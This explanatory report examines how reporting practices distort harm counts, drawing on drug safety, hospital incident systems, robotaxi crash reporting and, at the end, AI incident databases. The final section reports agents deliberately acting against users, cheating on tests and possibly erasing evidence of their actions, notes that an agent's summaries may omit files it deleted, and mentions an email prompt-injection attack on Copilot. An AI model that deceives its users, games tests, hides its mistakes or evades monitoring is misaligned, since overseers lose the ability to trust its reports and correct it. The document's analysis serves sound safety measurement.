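If reporting habits change in a predictable way as a drug ages, an analyst could correct for it. The best-known candidate for such a pattern is the Weber effect, named after J. C. P. Weber's work on anti-inflammatory painkillers in the 1980s. Reports on a new drug rise until about the end of its second year and then decline, even as more patients take it. The proposed explanation is that doctors watch a new drug closely and lose interest once it is familiar, so the decline is not evidence about the drug's safety.

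Later studies have mostly failed to find the Weber effect. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) examined 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010, and most did not follow the pattern. Reports typically rose for three quarters and then levelled off. The study came from AdverseEvents, a healthcare informatics company that may have had a commercial interest in the result, since it announced that the study had debunked a limitation of the FDA's data (AdverseEvents, 2014). But *Reporting rates of adverse reactions to specialty care medicines* (Modgill, Dormegny and Lewis, 2020) also found no evidence of the effect. It used sales as a stand-in for the number of patients, and reporting rose with sales.

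The Weber effect has not disappeared entirely. *Diverging Safety Signals* tracked European reports on three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Reports on one of them, nusinersen, peaked at the end of the second year and then fell by about 16% a year, while the other two showed no such pattern. The paper mentions that patients may have switched from nusinersen to another drug. If so, part of the fall reflects lower exposure, and a peak in the raw count is not enough to establish a Weber effect. Analysts have no standard curve to subtract from a count, either for a drug or for an AI model two years after its release.

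### Reports prompted by publicity

Publicity can increase reports of harm even when the harm itself has not changed. Drug safety researchers call this the notoriety effect, or a ripple effect when it spreads to similar drugs. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* examined German reports on medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children. Reports on methylphenidate and atomoxetine peaked in 2013, and the authors suggest that published warnings may have prompted them. They attribute a rise between 2017 and 2018 mainly to a law that required companies to forward non-serious reports. A drop between 2021 and 2022 may have occurred because people were busy reporting reactions to COVID-19 vaccines. These explanations are plausible, but the authors inferred them from the timing.

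American law firms run television advertisements that name a drug and a side effect and ask viewers who have had that side effect to call. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting* (2020) compared the volume of such advertising with 412,901 reports on 28 groups of drugs over a year and found no sign that the advertising increased reporting, contrary to a common suspicion. Publicity is therefore a possible explanation for a rise in reports, but an analyst has to check it in each case, including after a well-publicised failure of an AI product.

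### Comparing proportions instead of counts

Analysts can partly get round the missing number of patients by looking at what share of a drug's reports mention a particular reaction. The proportional reporting ratio is that share divided by the corresponding share for all other drugs. Suppose a database holds 200 reports on a drug, of which 20 mention liver injury, and 100,000 reports on other drugs, of which 1,000 mention it:

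(20 ÷ 200) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 100,000) = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

Liver injury makes up ten times as large a share of reports for this drug as for the others. That is a reason to investigate, but it does not mean that patients on the drug are ten times as likely to develop liver injury, because a drug with hardly any other side effects would also have a high ratio.

If doctors become busier and report only half as many reactions of every kind to this drug, the database gains 10 liver reports out of 100 instead of 20 out of 200, and the ratio is still 10. If only the liver reports halve, there are 10 among 190, and the ratio drops to about 5.3. If nine in ten liver reports disappear, it drops to 1.1 and nobody would investigate. Underreporting can also inflate the ratio. If doctors report every liver injury but only half of the other reactions, it rises to about 18.

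A close relative, the reporting odds ratio, makes the condition exact. It divides liver reports by non-liver reports for the drug (20 ÷ 180), does the same for all other drugs (1,000 ÷ 99,000), and divides the first result by the second, which gives 11. With s for the detection probability, as in the count formula, the relation to complete reporting is:

observed ratio = ratio under complete reporting × (s for liver injury ÷ s for other reactions, on this drug) ÷ (s for liver injury ÷ s for other reactions, on other drugs)

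If doctors are twice as likely to report a liver injury as a rash, this ratio is distorted only when that difference is larger or smaller for one drug than for the others.

A company could apply the same calculation to its AI incident record, with versions of an agent in place of drugs and wrongly deleted files in place of liver injuries. If clerks have less time and report half as much of everything about the new version, the ratio does not change. If the new version's summaries stop naming the files it deleted, only the deletion reports decrease, and the ratio falls just as it would if the agent had learned to check for customers with the same name. The ratio would also stay the same if every kind of incident became twice as common, so a company cannot use it to show that a product is safe overall.

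### How one signal masks another

The ratio can also fall because of reports about other drugs, an effect called masking. In the example, suppose another drug becomes notorious for liver injury and draws 9,000 additional reports, all of which mention liver injury. The comparison group now has 10,000 liver reports among 109,000, or 9.2%. The first drug's share is still 10%, so its ratio falls from 10 to 1.1, although nothing about the drug or its reports has changed.

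Masking can be severe in practice. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* searched FDA data for drugs linked to osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue. It included 34 negative controls, drugs with no expected link to the condition, which should have had odds ratios near 1. Their median was 0.16, as if they protected the bones, because reports on a few other drugs had raised the rate of osteonecrosis in the comparison group. Removing 383,790 reports that named either drugs against bone loss or an HIV medicine that had drawn lawsuits, which together contained 58% of all the osteonecrosis cases, raised the controls' median to 0.38. Removing reports on steroids as well raised it to 0.44. The distortion would have been much harder to measure without the negative controls.

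Masking is probably less of a problem in large databases. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites earlier work which found that important masking is uncommon there and mainly affects rarely reported events. The same study shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Methylphenidate accounted for 51.3% of the reports on the ADHD drugs studied, and signals for the other drugs grew 4.8-fold when the study used methylphenidate alone as the comparison. A single notorious product could dominate the comparison in the same way in a small collection of AI incidents.

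### Hospital reports against patients' charts

Hospitals also ask their staff to report incidents, and researchers can check patients' charts for what the reports missed. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) describes such a check for a random sample of 795 patients at three large American hospitals. In the Global Trigger Tool method, trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, search each chart for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result or an order for an antidote. When they find one, they investigate whether the patient was harmed, and a doctor checks the result.

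The authors compared this method with the hospitals' voluntary reports and with a set of automatic indicators that search the diagnosis codes in discharge records. American Medical News (2011) printed the counts by severity:

| Harm to the patient | Chart review | Discharge codes | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| Temporary, lengthened the stay | 124 | 7 | 2 |
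| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Needed life-saving treatment | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

Voluntary reports accounted for 4 events, or 1% of the combined total of 393. That total is the sum of the three columns, so any event found by more than one method is counted more than once. If there was such overlap, chart review found a larger share of the events than the 90% given in the paper.

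At one hospital, a team reviewed all the records on the sampled patients to provide a benchmark. Against that benchmark, the chart method identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered at least one adverse event, the discharge codes identified 5.8%, and the voluntary reports identified none. All three hospitals had well-funded safety programmes and had won outside recognition, so neglect does not obviously explain the missed events. Classen and colleagues caution that even the chart method gives only a minimum count, because nobody observed the care as it happened.

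*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG), studied a national sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Doctors had reviewed the patients' records and identified 302 harmful events. The inspectors then asked the hospitals which of these were in their incident systems. The hospitals answered for 293 events, and 40 of those (14%) were in the systems. Staff had reported two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. The hospitals answered about two years after the events and may have failed to find some reports, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

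All 189 hospitals that responded had an incident reporting system. According to administrators, staff did not think that 62% of all events belonged in it. Staff usually reported events like a further 25%, but had not done so this time. In some cases, staff saw no error or the harm was an expected side effect. In 11% of all events, the harm was slight or staff had put it right, much as the office agent might restore a deleted file without reporting it.

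Staff reported every fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 events related to catheters. Administrators worried that under-reporting steered resources towards harms that happen at a single moment, such as falls, and away from those that develop slowly, such as blood clots. AI incident reporting may well be uneven in a similar way. A deleted database is obvious at once, but when an agent enters slightly wrong figures for months, no particular moment prompts anyone to file a report.

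HHS OIG's 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, asked whether hospitals had captured 266 harm events among patients discharged in October 2018. They had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and the rest were unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The capture rate was higher than the earlier 14%, but this study counted other surveillance systems as well as incident reports. Hospitals had flagged 54% of the captured events through record reviews and 40% through real-time monitoring, so the rise does not show that staff had become more willing to report. Severe events were still no more likely to be captured than temporary ones.

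Hospitals underreport harmful events even when the law requires them to report. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems* estimated that, of all harmful events, 12% met a state's reporting requirements and hospitals reported 1%. Hospitals' own systems had not identified most of the reportable events that went unreported. Some hospitals also did not report events they knew about. Of the 94 events captured in the 2025 study, 15 required an outside report, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had made only five of those reports.

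### Voluntary reports in aviation

Aviation has tried harder than medicine to remove people's reasons for not reporting. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can submit reports. NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

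NASA warns users of its aviation incident database that the voluntary reports are not a random sample of events. The altitude deviations that pilots report, in which a plane strays from its assigned height, could be more than half of all such deviations or a small fraction of them. NASA also explains that near-collisions could seem more common in one area than in another merely because pilots in the first area know the reporting scheme better. It accepts the count only as a minimum for how many events took place.

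Protection from punishment makes people more willing to report, but the waiver may add a bias of its own. A pilot gains most from it after a violation that a controller has probably seen, and less after one that nobody else noticed, so it may increase reporting least for events with no other witness.

### Searching for harm instead of waiting for reports

Active surveillance searches a defined population's records for harm without waiting for reports. The FDA's Sentinel system, which grew out of a 2007 law, does this with the insurance claims and medical records of many millions of Americans. Participating insurers and health systems keep their own data in a common format. To answer a question about a drug, the FDA sends each of them the same program, and each runs it and returns the totals. Because the records show who received the drug and for how long, the FDA can calculate the rate of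 harm.

The blood thinner dabigatran illustrates the difference. After its approval in 2010, the FDA received far more reports of serious bleeding on dabigatran than on warfarin, which doctors had used for decades. The agency then used Sentinel's pilot version to count bleeding among new users of each drug and found no higher rate on dabigatran. Doctors already knew that warfarin caused bleeding and presumably saw little point in reporting it. A later FDA study of older patients did find more bleeding in the stomach and gut on dabigatran, though less in the brain, so the reports had some basis but were a poor guide to how the two drugs compared.

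Researchers can also use active surveillance to measure how much a reporting scheme misses. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the number of reactions per 10,000 daily doses in a spontaneous reporting database with the number in an active study of the same eye drops. If the first figure were 1 and the second 50, the scheme would be catching 2% of reactions. The reporting rate is based on doses sold and the active study's rate on doses used, so bottles bought but never opened would make the scheme look worse than it is.

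A falling count of reports is much better evidence that harm has fallen when the size of the exposed population is known. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* analysed data on all patients who took iguratimod, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, during a surveillance programme. Reactions became less common after the manufacturer issued safety advice, and changes in the number of patients did not explain the drop. However, the incidence had been highest straight after the launch, and the paper notes that people usually explain such a pattern by doctors looking harder for reactions to new drugs. Following every patient shows how many people were exposed, but the count of reactions still depends on someone recognising them.

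Sentinel has the same weakness, since it can find only harm that leaves a trace in the records, usually a diagnosis code. In Classen and colleagues' study, chart review found 354 events, but discharge codes identified only 35. Those indicators were older and cruder than Sentinel's, and the FDA can check a code by requesting the charts behind it. But these checks remove false alarms and do not recover harms that nobody coded. Active surveillance of AI agents likewise depends on what their logs contain.

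### How far the comparison with drugs goes

A drug has no part in writing a patient's chart. When a reviewer finds an order for an antidote there, a doctor wrote it.

Drugs whose harm resembles the illness they treat are a partial parallel. The FDA's file notes warn that a reported event may come from the underlying disease, but harm from a drug can also be mistaken for the disease. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, to suppress irregular heartbeats. When a patient on one of these drugs died suddenly, heart disease was the natural explanation, and it took a randomised trial to show that patients on the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Doctors would probably have become suspicious sooner if the drugs had killed by liver failure instead. The probability of detecting the harm therefore depended on a property of the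 drug, a mild form of system-dependent recording.

The encainide case was mild for two reasons. First, the way the drug caused harm did not change from year to year, so it could hide deaths but could not by itself make a rising death rate look like a falling one. An AI company, by contrast, can release a new version every few months, and each may describe its mistakes differently. Second, researchers in the trial could count the deaths in each group without deciding what had caused any of them. For an office agent, the nearest equivalent would be to check the customer files themselves rather than the agent's transcripts.

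## Evidence from cars that record their own crashes

A modern car, unlike a drug, produces some of the evidence of the harm it causes. Its sensors register the impact, its modem sends data to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer reports to the regulator. Companies can also measure how far their cars drive, which gives them the denominator for a crash rate. Drug regulators mostly lack an equivalent. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls autonomous vehicles the one field of AI where that problem "largely does not exist". That is true only where companies publish their mileage, and the crash count still depends on what the car sends and what the manufacturer reports.

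### What companies have to report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), require reports only from the manufacturers and operators that the agency names, not from private owners. The agency names 106 manufacturers and operators, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

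The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. For both kinds, a company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag deploys. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also applies if a vehicle is towed away. Companies must report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved.

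A crash counts only if the system was in use at some point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. This window captures crashes in which the system handed back control just before impact. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than one second before the first impact. A rule based only on who was driving at impact could have attributed many of these crashes to the human. Handing over control when a system reaches its limits may be sensible, but under that rule, a software update that changed the timing of the handover would also have changed the crash count.

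The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of a crash, so a crash it never hears about goes unreported. NHTSA defines notice broadly, and a news story, a complaint or a lawsuit counts even if the company has not verified it. Late or untruthful reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The version in force since June 2025 requires less reporting than the previous one. Companies no longer have to report every crash of an automated driving system, however slight, or Level 2 crashes in which a tow-away was the only trigger. The most serious crashes no longer have to be reported within one day. When two companies are connected with the same crash, one report is now usually enough, whereas before both had to file. Companies with nothing to report no longer have to confirm that every month. NHTSA found that duplicate reports had little investigative value and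 that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends. These changes are reasonable for an agency that uses the reports to find defects, but they make counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare. Also, when a company files no reports for a month, there is no longer a confirmation that it knew of no crashes.

### Why NHTSA warns against comparing companies

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that publishes the data, warns that the reports are not statistically representative of all crashes. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, because it knows about more of them. Most Level 2 cars are privately owned, and if the owner of a car with limited data recording doesn't mention that driver assistance was on, the crash may never enter the record.

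NHTSA expects reports on about 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving Level 2 systems, and it considers the second figure a high estimate. Yet Level 2 systems are in millions of cars, and robotaxi fleets are tiny by comparison. The count for automated driving systems must be higher largely because the rules for them also cover minor crashes and their operators learn of nearly all of them.

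The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the denominator for a crash rate has to come from elsewhere, often from the company's own publications. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types in the federal reports with the mix among human drivers, which requires no mileage data. Like the proportional reporting ratio for drugs, this method cannot show whether crashes overall are becoming more common.

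### Crashes that Tesla's cars did not transmit

NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot from 2021 to 2024 and reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which it was allegedly in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), issued when the agency closed the case, describes how Tesla learns of crashes. A car can send crash data only if it has a mobile connection and the crash has not damaged its antenna. Tesla also receives data mostly for crashes that set off an air bag, a seat belt tensioner or the part of the bonnet that protects pedestrians.

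NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes nationwide in 2021 included an air bag deployment. If Tesla crashes followed this pattern, Tesla would automatically learn of few of the other 82%. The 18% is not Tesla's actual detection rate, because seat belt tensioners can fire without an air bag and crashes on Autopilot may be more violent than average. But it suggests that the automatic data leave out a large share of crashes, and NHTSA did find Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of from the cars' data. Some severe crashes are missing too, because the damage can prevent a car from sending its data.

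Tesla's data were still probably better than its competitors'. Most of the other Level 2 manufacturers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers' claims. Tesla may therefore have reported more crashes because it detected a larger share of them, although NHTSA concluded that this did not fully account for the difference.

NHTSA based its finding on what had happened in individual crashes, using video and vehicle logs where they existed, rather than on a crash rate. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes with sufficient data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, long enough for an attentive driver to react. The agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla had by then recalled every model equipped with it. The incomplete record was enough to establish a defect, but the agency stated that the gaps left the actual rate of crashes on Autopilot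 uncertain.

Tesla's reporting has had other problems since. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA listed numerous crashes that Tesla had reported several months or more after they happened, and asked about system outages, faulty communication modules in the cars, and data sources that had failed to identify incidents as intended. According to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it told the agency it had fixed. In March 2026, during an investigation of Tesla's more advanced "Full Self-Driving" system in poor visibility, NHTSA said that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Ordinary technical failures like these can also lower the crash count.

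### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had much better data on its crash of October 2, 2023. In San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle, which ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not register her underneath it. The vehicle then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

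The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what NHTSA learned and when. In a video call the morning after the crash, Cruise employees summarised it without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical difficulties kept the relevant part from playing. That afternoon the company filed its written report, which had to describe events before, during and after the crash, and again left out the dragging. Employees also gave the agency a copy of the video that day, which showed the dragging. A further report ten days after the crash did not correct the omission.

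California suspended Cruise's driverless licence, and Fortune (2024) reports that the affair led to a purge of the company's leadership and the loss of about a quarter of its jobs. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, according to the news report *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash*. Two months later Cruise admitted providing a false record, intending to influence the investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can still pursue the charge if the company breaks the terms.

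Cruise reported the crash, so omitting the dragging would not have changed a count of crashes. But the written report described only a pedestrian thrown by another driver in front of a robotaxi that could perhaps do little about it. The dragging was a separate failure by the robotaxi itself. Without that information, an analyst sorting reports by cause or severity would have put the crash in the wrong category.

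The vehicle's software had not detected the woman under the car, so a summary based only on what the software registered might also have left out the dragging, even if no one meant to hide it. The cameras did record the movement, and NHTSA could correct the account because the company's employees had given it the video.

### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, offers the strongest evidence that a company's own crash records can support a claim of safety. It publishes its mileage and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

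| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The Waymo figures come from its reports under the Standing General Order, and the human figures come from police records. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed every vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Human drivers seldom report such minor contact to the police, so a comparison of all crashes would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

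NHTSA researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. If the police record the other 68%, the correction means dividing the recorded rate by 0.68. Without it, the human benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo still has an advantage, though it shrinks from 82% to about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for air-bag deployments or serious injuries. It has no estimate of underreporting for air-bag crashes, and it believes that leaving these rates uncorrected probably makes its own cars look worse by comparison.

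The correction is a national average, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. For crashes with only property damage, the company's page cites two estimates of the unreported share, 60% and 69.7%. Correcting for these would multiply the human crash rate by 2.5 or 3.3, respectively, which is a good reason to concentrate on injuries.

Waymo also matches driving conditions by using human crashes from the same counties, leaving out freeways, and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. To match police records, it excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle, even if the vehicle allegedly contributed to them. If a robotaxi braked abruptly and caused two other cars to collide, the comparison would omit the crash, although the federal order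 requires a report.

Waymo's recorded injury rate is 18% of the benchmark. If the benchmark is right, missing reports could explain the whole difference only if Waymo left out more than four-fifths of its injury crashes. That is hard to believe, because its cars are covered in cameras and drive in cities full of witnesses, and even Cruise reported the crash whose worst part it concealed. The figures by crash type also count against this explanation. Injury crashes were down 96% at intersections, where another driver can complain, and 97% for single-vehicle crashes, where there may be no outside witness. Missing reports should have produced a wider gap between these two figures. This evidence is not entirely consistent, though, since front-to-rear collisions also involve another driver and were down only 48%.

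*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco. It found a lower rate for Waymo than for human ride-hail drivers but a significantly higher one for Cruise, so the method does not favour every robotaxi company.

### Insurance claims as an outside check

Waymo supplies the crash reports in its own comparison with human drivers. Third-party liability claims instead come from people demanding payment for damage or injury they have suffered. The car does not have to detect anything, and its maker does not decide who files a claim. Claims against human drivers arise in the same way, so a comparison based on claims needs no correction for crashes that the police missed.

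The reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims to study Waymo's first 25 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with human drivers in the newest cars, which tend to have better safety equipment, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Claims and crash reports miss different things, so their agreement is more convincing than either source alone.

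The check is not fully independent, because Swiss Re did the study with Waymo. Liability claims also leave out crashes for which nobody holds the insured party responsible, and people may be more or less willing to claim against a large company than against another driver. These differences would have to be very large to produce a 90% gap.

Neither claims nor crash reports cover dangerous driving that ends without a collision. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that federal regulators are investigating whether a software fix worked, after reports continued of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Each violation is an incident, but if no child is hit, it produces no crash report or damage claim. A company could therefore have an excellent injury record and still have this problem. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while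 avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) notes that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete.

### What general-purpose AI lacks

Waymo's comparison depends on a unit of exposure that people already use for human drivers. A company that sells an office agent can count sessions, but one session may be a single question and another a day spent reorganising customer files. Outsiders usually don't know how many sessions there are or what mix of tasks they involve. Santoro describes the same difficulty in medicine, where the denominator could be all model outputs, all clinical decisions that a model informed, or all patient visits during which a model was running. Each choice gives a different rate for the same harms. Nearly all large American companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes.

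There is also no equivalent of the police records on human drivers. An insurance broker is unlikely to know how often its clerks deleted the wrong customer's file before it adopted the agent, so it cannot tell whether the agent is an improvement. It can compare one version of the agent with the next, but only if both versions' mistakes are equally likely to be discovered.

It is fairly safe to assume that this condition holds for serious crashes. A software update might change how reliably a car registers a slight scrape, but it will not stop an injured cyclist from going to hospital or a driver with a crushed door from calling an insurer. People harmed by an agent's mistake are often less likely to notice it. If the office agent had entered a slightly wrong premium for Maria Jansen instead of deleting her file, she might have paid it for years.

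An agent's transcript is also harder to interpret than Cruise's video. Anyone who watches the video can see the car drag a woman along the street, but a command that deletes the wrong file looks like any other delete command.

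## Evidence from AI incident databases and mandatory reports

No agency collects reports on AI agents as thoroughly as NHTSA collects reports on robotaxi crashes. The available evidence comes from public databases and reports required by a few laws, and each database or law has its own rules for which events it covers.

### How three databases count

The AI Incident Database depends on people sending in material, mostly news articles. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors pass on articles about incidents they happen to read, though some run searches or keyword alerts. Human editors then check that the material describes a particular event and group articles about the same event. If a few of the busiest contributors lost interest, the database would grow more slowly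 even if AI systems were causing more harm.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is mostly automatic. A news service groups articles into events, and language models sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The monitor held 5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents, over six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, although the two probably draw on many of the same sources. Duplicates account for some of the difference. The monitor processes articles in a four-day window, so a later article can create a second entry for the same event. For example, coverage of a death linked to a chatbot may continue for years as lawsuits proceed. The monitor also picks up articles about general patterns rather than specific events.

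Most of the results of a search can be duplicates and general articles. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The Agent Incident Registry covers only agents and similar systems. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including the press, security advisories, court records and academic demonstrations. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed up to 5 September 2026. Each event or campaign gets one record, however many people it affected, so a research demonstration that led to more than 30,000 real downloads counts the same in the percentages as a single deleted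 database. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked them all but could see the first person's choices, so there is no measure of how often two independent readers would agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

### What the Registry's percentages measure

The Registry labels harm as realised only if a real party suffered a real consequence. By that definition, 184 of its 487 records (38%) involve realised harm. This share depends mostly on how the events became public, so it does not measure the chance that an agent failure causes damage.

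| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by researchers or companies | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 field attacks and attacker-free failures, but in only 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations. This is roughly what one would expect from how each kind of event becomes public. When an agent fails harmlessly in an ordinary office, people rarely write about it, whereas security researchers try to publish a flaw before anyone exploits it. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data even if the user never clicked on it. The Registry lists this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. If researchers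 and companies had published half as many disclosures and demonstrations, the overall share of events with realised harm would have been about 53% instead of 38%, with no change in how the agents behaved.

Kumar and colleagues concentrate on the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involve realised harm. A single independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with realised harm, and leaving it out raises the share to 31%. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%, which they treat as a sign of how much the result depends on a few publishers, not as a better estimate. The usual 95% confidence interval around the 24% runs from 20% to 29%, but this is too narrow because it treats the records as independent. When they resampled whole sources instead of single records, the interval widened to between 15% and 38%.

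The higher rate of harm among more autonomous agents in the Registry also seems to reflect differences in the mix of disclosure types. Among the same 336 records, the share with realised harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for systems that need approval for important steps, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But attacks in the field and failures without an attacker make up 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous systems and only 7 of the 83 on assistants. Harm occurred at similar rates in these records, in 30 of the 33 for fully autonomous systems and 6 of the 7 for assistants. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole Registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure types, they got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise.

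However, fully autonomous systems may have more field failures on record because they fail more often, in which case the recalculation removes part of the real effect of autonomy. Checking this would require knowing how many tasks each kind of system carried out, and the Registry does not include those figures. Companies also rarely publish cases in which a safeguard worked. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources give no information on how the safeguards performed.

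### Catalogues and the companies that publish

A company that describes its own agents' misbehaviour in detail will appear often in incident catalogues. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which accompanies a risk assessment from February and March 2026, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 cases that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of its new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post.

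These numbers cannot show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that Google's and Meta's never do. Anthropic would look better if it had published shorter system cards. Of the remaining 20 cases, companies shared two anonymously, and METR chose 18 from its own tests because they seemed the most interesting. METR had judged more than 100 solutions in those tests to be cheating, so the list also omits most of the cheating METR found.

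METR reports that no agent in the 44 cases took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This fairly describes the list, but a list of known incidents would contain few such cases even if they were common, because an agent that successfully erased the evidence would have left METR nothing to find. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not report. It also used Claude Opus 4.7 to score the severity of each case within broad tiers, and seven of the cases involve that model.

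### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to judge trends without treating the number of database entries as a measure of risk. An analyst first writes a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to the danger, which event counts as harm, and what period the question covers. In their self-harm example, the analyst asks in how many conversations a year a chatbot encourages American users' suicidal thoughts or fails to discourage them.

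The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately and grades the evidence for each. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as a crash registry. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those are also missing, asks experts for a plausible range. The analyst abstains when the experts cannot agree or when the top of their range is more than a hundred times the bottom. The weaker grade determines the confidence in the overall result.

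In the self-harm example, incident databases were supposed to provide a minimum estimate of harm. A search of the AI Incident Database found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Because one entry can cover many conversations, an AI program estimated how many instances of harm each entry represented. The total was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two composite entries account for nearly all of the increase. One concerns OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other concerns an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. Neither is a count of conversations in which a chatbot gave a bad answer, so even 10,014 is doubtful as a minimum. Only six of the 12 entries for 2025 described what happened to an individual person.

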